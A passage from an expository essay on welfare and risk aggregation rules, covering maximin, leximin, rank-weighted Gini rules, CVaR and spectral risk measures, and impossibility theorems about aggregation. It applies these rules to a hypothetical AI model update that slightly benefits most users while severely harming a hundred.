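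Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, considers the possible repairs and rejects them. One is to put the zero at the worst possible life, but there seems to be no such life, since any amount of suffering could be greater. Another is to reset the zero for each decision at the lowest level anyone might reach. Nebel's counterexample to this repair uses γ = ½, which amounts to adding square roots. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can raise both by 1 or Bob alone by 3. With the zero at their current level, the first option scores 2 and the second about 1.73. Adding a third option that would make both worse off by 100 lowers the zero by 100, even though nobody would choose that option. The first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), which score about 20.10 and 20.15, so helping Bob alone now ranks first. Nebel concludes that we should reject the Atkinson rules altogether. A developer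 who is sure that every level is well above zero can still use them, but this is hardest to be sure of when harms are severe.

### Maximin and Rawls's argument for it

Maximin depends only on the worst-off person's level, so it ranks A first without needing a zero point or a parameter. AI researchers have applied the idea to training. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, protects the worst-served group of people rather than the worst-off individual.

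The best-known defence of judging outcomes by how the worst off fare comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would agree on for their society's institutions if they did not know their own social position, talents or interests, a situation he called the original position. He thought they would judge each arrangement by the worst place they might occupy in it, and so would adopt the difference principle, which evaluates institutions by how the least advantaged fare. He did not recommend such caution for every gamble, but thought it made sense when people have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and have other options that could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

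Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected to maximin with the case of someone who has a dull, badly paid job offer in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to take the Chicago job. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a possible disaster settle a decision regardless of how unlikely it is.

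Harsanyi also criticized the difference principle itself, using the example of a doctor who has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to treat the otherwise healthy one. More generally, he objected that the principle puts the smallest interest of the worst-off person above the most important interests of everyone else.

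Rawls accepted that the principle has such implications and defended them with Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they have no prior right to is not using them as a means. Even if it were, he argued, denying one person a large benefit to give another a trivial one would be a worse case of it. Rawls had also said in 1974 that he did not intend the criterion for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients.

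That restriction weakens the antibiotic example, but it also makes it less clear that Rawls's argument supports using maximin to choose between software updates. The flight example has a different weakness as an argument for version B, because the traveller who runs the risk also gets the better job if all goes well. By contrast, once version B is released, the 100 have lost half their well-being and the benefits have gone to other people. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were not really disagreeing about decision theory. In his view, Rawls's model, which leaves out probabilities, expresses an ideal of autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonality.

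### What leximin repairs

Even someone who shares Rawls's ideals has reason to avoid plain maximin, because it uses only the lowest level in the list. Suppose version D is like B except that it leaves 100,000 users at 500. The lowest level is 500 in both, so maximin ranks them equal, although D harms a thousand times as many people.

Maximin also fails in a less obvious way, because it violates separability. Some of the million users are bound to be in a terrible state for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If one of them is at 300 under both A and B, the minimum is 300 either way, so maximin ranks the two updates equal, and the presence of one unaffected person completely hides the harm to the 100.

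Leximin fixes both, because it compares the next worst off whenever there is a tie. B and D tie on the 100 worst-off users, but the 101st is at 1,001.1 under B and 500 under D, so B ranks higher. When the unaffected user is at 300, A and B tie on that user, but the next worst off is at 1,001 under A and 500 under B, so A ranks higher.

Leximin does not address Harsanyi's main objection. If version E leaves everyone at 501, 100 people are one unit better off than under B, and 999,900 are about 500 units worse off. Maximin and leximin both rank E above B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example in which leximin favors using a pill to stop one person's headaches from getting slightly worse over curing thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious chronic disease. Moderate prioritarian rules give far less priority to the worst off. In the Atkinson family, γ would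 have to be about 4,600 before E ranked above B.

We could restrict absolute priority to people below some line. A sufficientist rule first compares outcomes by a prioritarian sum that treats everyone above the line as if they were on it, and uses well-being above the line only to break ties. With the line at 600, this rule ranks A above B, and B above both D and E, which is what most critics of version B would want. But if one user slipped from 600 to 599, no improvement for people already above 600 could compensate, however large it was and however many people it benefited.

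### Weighting people by rank

A generalized Gini rule lists people from worst off to best off, so that w₍₁₎ is the lowest level and w₍ₙ₎ the highest, and computes

k₁w₍₁₎ + k₂w₍₂₎ + … + kₙw₍ₙ₎, with k₁ > k₂ > … > kₙ > 0

The standard Gini weights are the odd numbers, from 1 for the best off up to 2n − 1 for the worst off. Spectral risk measures in finance apply the same principle to ranked losses. In *(U,V)-ordering and a duality theorem for risk aversion and Lorenz-type orderings*, Giovagnoli and Wynn (2018) study the mathematical link between weighting levels and weighting ranks.

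With the standard weights, the worst-off fraction p of the population receives a share 1 − (1 − p)² of the total weight. For the 100 users in version B, p is 0.0001 and the share is about 0.0002, twice what the utilitarian average gives them. B's weighted average is then 1,001.1 − 0.00019999 × 501.1, or about 1,000.9998, so A wins by roughly 0.0002. B would have won if it had harmed 99 users instead of 100. The standard weights at most double a small group's influence, so they protect only weakly against rare harms. Replacing the exponent 2 with 10 would give the group about ten times its influence under the utilitarian average.

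Fleurbaey and colleagues also describe much steeper "geometric" weights (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), under which the worst-off person always counts for more than all the others combined. This puts A far ahead, but it makes the ranking depend on the size of the population. For two people, (3, 10) beats (5, 5) by 16 to 15. If we copy each person once, the equal outcome wins by 75 to 66, which violates replication invariance. The standard weights avoid this because the share of weight given to the worst-off group depends only on the proportion of the population in that group.

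One clear advantage of rank weights over the Atkinson family is that they work with negative levels and don't depend on where zero is set, because adding a constant to every level raises every weighted average equally. The philosopher Lara Buchak has also given them a rationale close to Harsanyi's. She keeps his observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, but argues that this observer should give extra weight to the worse possibilities, which leads to a generalized Gini rule.

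Rules that weight people by rank violate separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not change which option ranks higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with three people, weighted 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off. The first option leaves Able at 50 and Baker at 100, and the second leaves them at 54 and 90. Rick is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the second option wins by 392 to 390. If he is at 10, the first wins by 230 to 228, because Able is no longer the worst off and his gain of 4 counts for less. A developer using such a rule to compare two updates would therefore need to know how well off users are even if neither update affects them.

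## Risk measures that average the worst cases

A bank's portfolio could have many different values next week, and its regulators want a single number for how bad the bad outcomes could be. Finance now measures this with rank-weighted averages, which have the same mathematical form as the generalized Gini rules, with possible outcomes in place of people.

### Why finance moved away from value at risk

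For many years the standard measure was value at risk (VaR), a percentile of the loss distribution. VaR at 99% is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. With a million users and losses measured from the starting level of 1,000, VaR at 99% depends on the 10,000th user from the bottom. That user gains 1 under version A and 1.1 under version B, so VaR ranks B first. It would still rank B first if 9,999 users, rather than 100, ended with nothing.

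*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) describes portfolios with the same shape as version B. Like an insurer, they usually earn a little and very rarely lose a great deal. VaR is the smallest loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If the rare loss is less likely than that share, VaR is negative and shows no risk. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) argues that it is more natural to ask how large the average loss is in those worst cases.

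VaR also has a less obvious defect. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. If R(X) is the risk of a position with uncertain profit X, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if Y pays at least as much as X in every case, then R(Y) ≤ R(X).
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y).
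- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a position by a positive number h multiplies its risk by h.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount a to a position lowers its risk by a.

Subadditivity means that combining two positions creates no extra risk. A regulator relies on this when each branch of a bank sets aside capital for its own risk, because the branches' total should then be enough for the whole bank.

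VaR has the other three properties but can violate subadditivity. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori show this with two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with a probability of 3%, 90 with a probability of 2%, and 100 otherwise, for an average of 98.9. The VaR of each bond, which is the smallest loss in its worst 5% of cases, is 98.9 − 90 = 8.9. The pair has a 6% chance of paying only 170, against an average of 197.8, so its VaR is 27.8, which is more than the two separate VaRs combined (17.8). A manager who minimized VaR would therefore put all the money into one bond. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases satisfies subadditivity here, because it is 27.8 for the pair and 20.9 for each bond, or 41.8 combined.

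The same thing can happen when teams test product changes separately. Suppose two features each make 0.6% of users lose 500 units, and the two groups don't overlap. Each feature passes a check on the first percentile because fewer than 1% of users lose anything. If the developer releases both, 1.2% of users lose 500 units, and the combined product fails the check.

Researchers disagree about how often VaR's failures of subadditivity matter in finance. *Subadditivity re–examined* (Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) uses theory and simulations to argue that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so its failures elsewhere don't by themselves justify adopting a more complicated measure. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives a counterexample with two independent losses whose tails are so heavy that VaR violates subadditivity at every level. The dispute is secondary for version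 B, because VaR would not reflect the severity of the 100 losses even if it were always subadditive.

In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for market risk. Expected shortfall is another name for conditional value at risk (CVaR). In *Submodular Risk Measures*, Wang and Yu (2026) call it the standard measure for market risk in banking.

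### Computing CVaR

CVaR at 99% averages the levels of the worst-off 1% of users. Under version B, these are the 100 users at 500 and 9,900 of the users at 1,001.1, and their average is about 996.1. Under version A, the average is 1,001, so A ranks first.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives CVaR without locating the percentile first. For a loss L and a tail share s,

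CVaR = the minimum over t of t + (average of max(L − t, 0)) / s

The formula takes a threshold t, averages the amount by which losses exceed t across all cases (counting losses below t as zero excess), divides that average by the tail share s, and adds t. Raising t slightly adds the full increase to the result, but it also subtracts the increase multiplied by the share of cases above t and divided by s. The two effects cancel when the share of cases above t equals s, so the threshold that minimizes the result is the value at risk (VaR).

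In version B, nearly everyone has a loss of −1.1, and 100 users have a loss of 500. With s at 1%, a threshold of 0 gives 0.05/0.01 = 5, a threshold of −1.1 gives −1.1 + 0.05011/0.01 = 3.911, and a threshold of −2 gives about 93. The minimum is 3.911, which corresponds to a level of 996.089.

The formula made CVaR practical to optimize. The expression is convex in t, and if losses are also convex in the decision, any local minimum is the overall minimum. With a sample of scenarios, minimizing a portfolio's CVaR becomes a linear program, which software can solve quickly. VaR calculated from scenarios can have many local minima, so an optimizer may stop at a poor one. Because the formula uses only ordinary averages, researchers can also use it to train AI models.

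Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that no single loss value occurs with positive probability. Version B consists almost entirely of values that do, so the natural shortcut of averaging everyone at or below the first percentile gives the wrong answer. The first percentile in version B is 1,001.1, and all million users are at or below it, so the shortcut returns the ordinary average of 1,001.05 and ranks B first. A correct calculation includes only enough of the users tied at 1,001.1 to fill the 1%.

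Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the definitions in use and showed that the shortcut is not always coherent, while the correct definition is. They also showed that the correct definition gives a value that changes continuously with the tail share. The percentile for version B, by contrast, stays at 1,001.1 for every share above 0.01% and then drops to 500.

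### Users in the place of possible outcomes

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, asked what other weights would produce a coherent measure. Sort N equally likely outcomes from the worst, x₍₁₎, to the best, x₍N₎, and define the risk as

−(φ₁x₍₁₎ + φ₂x₍₂₎ + … + φ_N x₍N₎)

Acerbi proved that this measure is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to 1, and never increase as outcomes improve. Measures that meet these conditions are called spectral risk measures. VaR puts all its weight on a single rank and none on the worse outcomes below it, so it fails the last condition.

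If we replace the N outcomes with N users and drop the minus sign, a spectral measure becomes a welfare rule that weights people by rank. From here on, we give CVaR as a well-being level, so higher is better.

| In finance | Among users |
|---|---|
| A possible outcome and its probability | A level of well-being and the share of users at it |
| Expected profit | Utilitarian average |
| CVaR | Average level of the worst-off share |
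| Worst possible outcome | Maximin |
| Spectral measure | Rank-weighted average |

The generalized Gini rules are the spectral measures whose weights are all positive and strictly decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. The average and CVaR are also spectral measures, because these measures can give several ranks the same weight or no weight.

Acerbi's condition that better outcomes never get more weight than worse ones makes a risk measure reward diversification. Applied to welfare, the same condition ensures that a Pigou–Dalton transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers the score. Such a transfer can lower the score under VaR, because taking a unit from the user at the first percentile to help someone worse off may lower that percentile.

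Some coherent risk measures are not spectral. Berkhouch, Lakhnati and Righi (2019), in *Spectral risk measures and uncertainty*, note that spectral measures are the only coherent ones with two further properties. First, they depend only on how outcomes are distributed, so it doesn't matter which user has which level of harm. Second, when two losses rise and fall together, their combined risk is exactly the sum of their separate risks. For example, if ranking users by how much each of two features harms them gives the same order, the risk of releasing both features is the sum of the risks of releasing each one.

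As the tail share shrinks from 100% to a single user, CVaR moves from the utilitarian average to maximin. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) explains that every other spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail shares. The standard Gini weights, for instance, average CVaR over all tail shares, weighting each share in proportion to its size. Wide tails therefore get the most weight, which is why the standard Gini rule rejected version B by only 0.0002.

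Van Beesten (2024), in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, scores all spectral measures from 0 (the average) to 1 (the worst case), with CVaR at 99% scoring 0.99. The score depends on a parameter, which van Beesten suggests choosing to match how heavy the tail of losses is. The standard Gini weights score 1/3 for evenly spread losses, 0.39 for losses with an exponential tail, and 1/2 when only the weight on the very worst cases matters. Version B is close to this last case, where the Gini weights score the same as CVaR over the worst half of users, and the two rules do give A almost exactly the same tiny lead.

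### A guarantee for groups nobody has listed

CVaR also limits how badly any large enough group can fare on average. Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper proves that the average over any event with a probability of at least s can't be worse than CVaR with tail share s. So no group containing at least 1% of users has an average level below CVaR at 99%. For version B, every group of 10,000 users or more averages at least 996.1, whether the group is defined by age, language, medical history or a trait no evaluator has thought of.

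This partly makes up for the limits of a breakdown by group, because the developer doesn't need to know what the harmed users have in common.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover smaller groups, such as the 100 harmed users, whose average is 500. It can also be very conservative for larger ones. A real group of 10,000 users, such as the speakers of one language, would probably contain only a few of the 100, so its average would be well above 996.1.

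In small populations, CVaR can be lower than the average of any actual group of at least the required size, because the tail may include a fraction of a person. With three users at 0, 600 and 900, the worst half is the first user and half of the second, so CVaR is (0 + 300)/1.5 = 200. The worst group containing at least half the users has two members and averages 300. With a million users, 1% is exactly 10,000 people, so CVaR equals the average of the worst 10,000.

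### How CVaR differs from prioritarianism

People outside the tail don't affect CVaR. Suppose version F is like B except that it raises 990,000 of the unharmed users to 2,000. The worst 10,000 outcomes are the same in F as in B, so F's CVaR at 99% is also 996.1 and A still ranks first, although F's average is about 1,990. Every prioritarian rule ranks F above B, and even the Atkinson rule with γ = 3 ranks F far above A. A mixture of CVaR and the average avoids the tie between B and F because it gives everyone some weight.

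CVaR also violates separability. Suppose 10,000 users are at 300 under both A and B, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. They fill the worst 1% in both versions, so CVaR at 99% is 300 for each, and the harm to the 100 no longer affects the comparison. CVaR is more robust than maximin, which fails in the same way with a single such user, but 1% of a large population may well be in a terrible state at any time.

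A developer could avoid this by ranking users by how much they lose instead of how badly off they end up. The 10,000 unaffected users would then leave the tail and the 100 would return to it. The two methods agree in the running example because everyone starts at 1,000, but in general they protect different people. A user who falls from 2,000 to 1,400 loses more than one who falls from 600 to 100, so a rule based on losses ranks the first user as more harmed, even though the second ends up far worse off. Financial risk measures usually take losses as their input, so a developer who borrows one has to decide whether to rank users by their losses or by where they end up.

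Wang and Yu's work on submodularity describes how people's losses interact under CVaR. Submodularity implies that a further loss in one case never adds more to the total risk when another case is already worse, and it often adds less. If 100 users are at 500, lowering another user from 1,001.1 to 600 reduces CVaR at 99% by about 0.04. If 10,000 users are at 500, the same harm does not change CVaR, because those users already fill the tail. The harm is equally bad for that user in both cases, and a prioritarian score would fall by the same amount in each.

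CVaR weights people by rank and not directly by level, and it gives everyone in the tail the same weight. If the worst-off 10,000 users are all at 500, CVaR at 99% is 500. It is also 500 if half of them are at 0 and half at 1,000, as long as nobody else is below 1,000. Any prioritarian rule would rank the equal outcome higher, and so would a spectral measure that gives more weight to worse-off people within the tail. Bäuerle and Glauner describe rules that first transform each level and then weight by rank. A welfare rule of that kind would again require choosing a transformation and, for the Atkinson functions, a zero point.

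Despite these differences, CVaR can show when the choice between the two approaches doesn't matter. Giovagnoli and Wynn build on a classical equivalence between comparing levels and comparing ranks. By this equivalence, one version has at least as high a CVaR as another at every tail share if and only if the utilitarian rule and every prioritarian rule rank it at least as high. Spectral measures then also rank it at least as high, because they are mixtures of CVaRs.

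If the majority's extra gain under version B were 0.05 instead of 0.1, A would have the higher CVaR at every tail share, and none of these rules could rank B above A. With an extra gain of 0.1, the CVaR ranking changes as the tail widens, so people who all accept Pigou–Dalton can still disagree about how to rank A and B.

### Choosing the tail share

The table shows version B's CVaR at several tail shares, with and without a cap of 5 on changes in either direction. Version A is at 1,001 in every row.

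| Tail share | Users averaged | B, no cap | B, capped at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (average) | 1,000,000 | 1,001.05 | 1,001.10 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000.9998 | 1,001.099 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000.60 | 1,001.09 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 996.09 | 1,001.04 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 991.08 | 1,000.98 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950.99 | 1,000.49 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 500 | 995 |

The cap lowers the tail share below which A ranks first from about 50.1% to 0.61%, so CVaR at 99%, which averages the worst 1% of cases, ranks B first.

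A short formula explains both numbers. Let p be the share of users who suffer the harm, d the distance between their level and everyone else's, and g the extra gain that everyone else gets compared with A. As long as the tail is at least as wide as the harmed group, CVaR for version B is lower than the level of its unharmed users by pd/s. A therefore ranks first when

s < pd/g

Here p is 0.0001, d is 501.1 and g is 0.1, which gives a limit of 50.11%. The cap raises the recorded level of the 100 users from 500 to 995, which lowers d to 6.1 and the limit to 0.61%.

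CVaR at 99% gives each user in the worst 1% a hundred times the weight they have in the ordinary average. It would rank A first if as few as two users fell to 500, whereas the average would require 200 users to fall that far. With 100 harmed users, CVaR at 99% ranks A first once their levels fall below 991.1, whereas the average does so only once they fall below 1.1. A cap of 5 keeps every recorded level at 995 or above, so even CVaR at 99% misses the harm. It would detect the harm with any cap above 8.9, whereas the average needs a cap above 998.9.

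The tail can also be too narrow. If it contains fewer people than the harm affects, CVaR can't show how many were harmed. At a tail share of 0.01%, version B, which leaves 100 users at 500, gets the same score of 500 as version D, which leaves 100,000 users at 500. At 1%, B scores 996.1 and D scores 500, but a version that leaves 10,000 users at 500 also scores 500. A narrow tail also makes CVaR somewhat more like maximin, which gives extreme priority to the worst off. At 0.01%, CVaR ranks version E, which leaves everyone at 501, above B, although at 1% it ranks B far above E.

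For a harm of known size, a useful tail share therefore lies between p and pd/g. In version B that range runs from 0.01% to 50.11%. The cap narrows it to between 0.01% and 0.61%, which excludes the usual choice of 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 90%, 95% and 99% as the levels people commonly consider, which correspond to tail shares of 10%, 5% and 1%. These are conventions for portfolios, and there is no reason to expect them to suit a harm that affects one user in 10,000 on a scale that gives it little weight.

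A pass/fail scale is a more extreme case of the same problem. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the average loss in the tail is p/s when the failure rate p is below the tail share s, and 1 otherwise. CVaR therefore ranks versions by failure rate, except that it ties all versions whose failure rates exceed the tail share.

A developer rarely knows p and d in advance, and their values differ between harms. The developer can report CVaR at several tail shares, such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, or combine them in a spectral measure, which gives a single ranking but requires deciding how much each share should count. With equal weights on the average and CVaR at 99%, A would rank first if at least four users fell to 500, and improvements to the other 99% would still improve the score. CVaR over the narrowest tails would reveal the rarest harms but is the hardest to estimate, since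 the worst 0.01% of a 10,000-user sample is one person.

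## Proofs that no rule meets every reasonable demand

Averages let tiny gains to many people outweigh a severe loss to a few, and maximin lets one person's tiny gain outweigh large losses to everyone else. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* that no rule can avoid both problems and also satisfy three standard conditions.

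Their theorem concerns two demands, which we can call no sacrifice and no veto:

- No sacrifice: a substantial gain to a worst-off person who is poor is worth a tiny loss to each of the best-off people, however many there are, as long as they stay rich.
- No veto: for at least one size of population, a small enough loss to one person is worth large enough gains to everyone else.

Survey respondents often accept both. Sakamoto illustrates "no sacrifice" with a very expensive drug that greatly helps a few patients with an intractable disease, at a small cost to everyone else. The "no veto" demand is weaker still. A rule meets it by accepting a one-unit loss for one user when everyone else gains a million units.

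The three conditions are weak Pareto (one outcome ranks above another if everyone is better off in it), the Pigou–Dalton principle and replication invariance. The ranking must also be transitive, which means that if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.

### The proof in numbers

Suppose a gain of 50 to a worst-off person below 600 is worth a loss of 5 to each of any number of people above 900. Suppose also that, among five people, gains of 50 to four of them are worth a loss of 5 to the fifth.

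Outcome P leaves one person at 500 and four at 1,000. Outcome Q leaves the one at 495 and the four at 1,050. By no veto, Q is at least as good as P. Now copy both outcomes 200 times and start from the copies of Q:

1. There are 200 people at 495 and 800 at 1,050.
2. Give one of the 200 an extra 50 units and take 5 from each of the 800. By no sacrifice, the result is at least as good.
3. Share the 50 units equally among the 200, so that each ends up 0.25 higher than before. This takes a series of Pigou–Dalton transfers, so the result is again at least as good.
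4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten more times. The 200 are now at 497.75 and the 800 at 995.

In the final outcome, all 1,000 people are worse off than in the copies of P, where 200 are at 500 and 800 are at 1,000. By weak Pareto, the copies of P are better than the final outcome, which is at least as good as the copies of Q. By replication invariance, P is therefore better than Q, which contradicts the starting point.

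Using other numbers changes only how many copies and rounds we need. Each round takes 4,000 units from the rich and gives 50 to the poor, and each poor person gains less as more of them share the 50. Weakening the conditions doesn't help much either. Fleurbaey and colleagues derive a similar contradiction without weak Pareto, with a ban on cycles in place of transitivity, and with a no-veto demand that applies only to large populations.

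### Why refusing the sacrifice leads to maximin

Suppose we drop "no veto" and extend "no sacrifice" to every level of well-being. Then any gain to a worst-off person, however small, justifies some sufficiently small loss to the better off. Together with the three conditions, this forces us to accept maximin whenever the lowest levels differ.

In the running example, version B leaves 100 users at 500 and the rest at 1,001.1, while version E leaves everyone at 501. Suppose a gain of 0.5 to a worst-off user is worth a loss of 0.01 to each of the others. If we start with 1,000 copies of B, about 50,000 rounds of giving and sharing lower the majority to 500.9 and raise the 100,000 worst-off users only to 500.25. Everyone would be better off at 501, so E must rank above B, as it does under maximin.

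Keeping the poverty line avoids this result. The sufficientist rule, which gives absolute priority to people below a line, meets the limited version of the no-sacrifice condition and still ranks B above E when the line is at 600. But it violates the no-veto condition, because no gain to people above the line can make up for a tiny loss to one person below it. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest, without endorsing it, a weaker condition that requires gains to outweigh a small loss only when the people who gain are also below the line.

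### What each rule gives up

Every rule in this table satisfies weak Pareto, and under none of them does a Pigou–Dalton transfer make things worse.

| Rule | No sacrifice | No veto | Replication invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, prioritarian rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR at a fixed percentage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin, leximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficientist rule | Yes, below the line | No | Yes |
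| Geometric rank weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average of the worst-off 100 people | Yes | Yes | No |

CVaR fails the no-sacrifice condition because the condition must hold for any number of well-off people, and when there are enough of them, some are in the tail, where their losses count. This may be surprising, because CVaR ignores everyone outside the tail, so losses to the majority don't count when the harmed users fill it.

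In version B, the worst-off 1% consists of the 100 harmed users and 9,900 others. Suppose we raise one of the 100 from 500 to 550 and take 0.01 from each user in the majority. Within the worst-off 1%, one person gains 50 units and 9,900 people lose 99 units in total, so CVaR at 99% falls. If each lost only 0.001, CVaR would rise, but with ten million users in the same proportions it would fall again. Small losses can offset a large gain within the worst-off 1%, just as they can in an ordinary average.

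A compromise rule that gives half the weight to the average and half to the lowest level fails when several people share the lowest level. Helping one of them at a small loss to everyone else doesn't raise that level, and the losses lower the average.

The theorem applies to per-user scores such as averages, rates and CVaR at a fixed percentage, because they are all replication invariant. If such a score always rises when everyone becomes better off and never falls after a Pigou–Dalton transfer, it must violate the no-sacrifice or no-veto condition, whatever its weights. Sakamoto explains that under replication invariance, one person's influence on the score must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the population n grows. Only absolute priority for that person can stop the rest of the population from outweighing them.

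To meet both demands, the score has to depend on the number of people. A simple way to do this is to average over the worst-off 100 users, whatever the total number of users. Then at most 99 well-off people's losses can count against a gain to the worst-off person, and those losses never outweigh the gain if each is small enough. But with a million users this rule is the same as CVaR at a tail share of 0.01%, so it also ties version B with version D, which leaves 100,000 users at 500, and ranks E above B. The No veto demand doesn't rule out these rankings, because it protects the majority only when a single person stands to lose.

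### Counting people by number or by share

Sakamoto replaces the no-veto condition with two stronger ones. Quantitative aggregation requires that large enough gains to some fixed number of people, such as ten, outweigh a small loss to one other person, however large the population. Ratio aggregation requires this only when the gains go to a fixed share of the population, such as half.

The fixed-number version conflicts with the no-sacrifice condition even without replication invariance and Pigou–Dalton. Suppose, as before, that a gain of 50 to a worst-off person justifies a loss of 5 to each of any number of rich people. Suppose also that gains of 50 to each of ten people justify a loss of 5 to one other person. Take 11 people at 500 and 1,210 at 1,000.

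First, each of the 11 gains 50 units in turn, and each time every one of the 1,210 loses 5. The 11 are now at 550 and the 1,210 at 945. Next, one of the 11 loses 5 units eleven times, and each time ten rich people who haven't yet received anything gain 50 each. After this is repeated for all 11, each of the 1,210 has gained exactly once. The 11 end at 495 and the 1,210 at 995. Each step was supposed to leave things at least as good, but everyone has lost 5 units.

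A rule can satisfy the version with a fixed share together with no sacrifice, Pigou–Dalton and a stronger form of the Pareto condition, but only if it violates replication invariance. Half of a large population is many people, so a rule can let half a million gains outweigh a loss without letting ten do so.

Sakamoto also proves that if the no-sacrifice condition applies without any poverty or affluence line, leximin is the only rule that satisfies it together with replication invariance, impartiality between people and the stronger Pareto condition. This result concerns outcomes with the same number of people, and it goes further than the maximin result because it also settles ties.

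Geometric rank weights, which Fleurbaey and Tungodden offered as a way to satisfy both of their demands, violate ratio aggregation. Sakamoto considers a form that applies the weights to the square roots of people's levels and gives each person about 1% less weight than the next worse-off person. This rule ranks a million people at 100 above a population with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300. By rank 1,000 the weights are so small that tripling nearly everyone's level can't make up for one person's loss of 10.

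He proposes a different score:

V = λ × (total shortfall below a poverty line, as a negative number) + (1 − λ) × (average level)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and may change with the size of the population. The shortfall is a total, so an individual's contribution to it doesn't shrink as the population grows.

With the line at 600, version B's total shortfall is 100 × 100 = 10,000. A λ of only 0.00001 makes the penalty 0.1, more than B's lead of 0.05 on the average, so A ranks first. E's penalty would be 990, so B still ranks far above E. If the assistant grew to a billion users in the same proportions, B's penalty would rise from 0.1 to 100, although its average wouldn't change.

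λ must be much larger to meet the demands in general than to reject version B. With gains of 50, losses of 5 and a required share of one half, λ has to be between about 0.09 and 0.83 in a large population. At 0.1, one user's fall from 600 to 500 would cancel a gain of about 11 units for every other user. The score also needs uncapped data. If the developer records no level below 995, nobody appears to be under the line, and the score reduces to the average.

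Sakamoto points out that his score still permits a large sacrifice for large gains. With λ at 0.2 and the line at zero, one person could be allowed to fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else could rise from 100 to 200. He names his example after Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Capping the value of further gains could rule out such a sacrifice, but gains to people near the cap would then count for almost nothing.

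### Limited aggregation

Another option is to give up transitivity. Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing two outcomes by who has the greatest complaint. A person's complaint is how much they would lose by getting one outcome instead of the other, with some extra weight for the worse off. Only the largest complaint matters unless there is a tie, so no number of tiny complaints can outweigh a large one.

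Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this method meets both demands and replication invariance but can produce circular rankings. If complaints are differences between square roots, then (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). Measuring each complaint against the best the person could get under any available option prevents this. However, an option can then be acceptable when there are many alternatives but unacceptable when only one of those alternatives remains. Two of the three authors reject this result, and the third does not.

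In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a worker named Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will not end for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

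Comparing only the largest complaints goes too far in the other direction, because it would also save one person from death instead of any number from paralysis. Limited aggregation allows numbers to count in such cases. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues for saving a large number of people from being permanently bedridden at the cost of one death, but never for preventing very minor harms at that cost. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's rule, called Aggregate Relevant Claims, in five steps:

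1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

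Suppose we know who will be harmed under version B. Each of those 100 users has a claim to A worth 501 units, plus any extra weight for being at 500. Each of the other 999,900 has a claim to B worth 0.1. If 0.1 is too little to be relevant to 501, we ignore those claims and choose A, even if B would harm only one user. If B offered the majority an extra 200 units each, their claims might be relevant, and B would then win easily.

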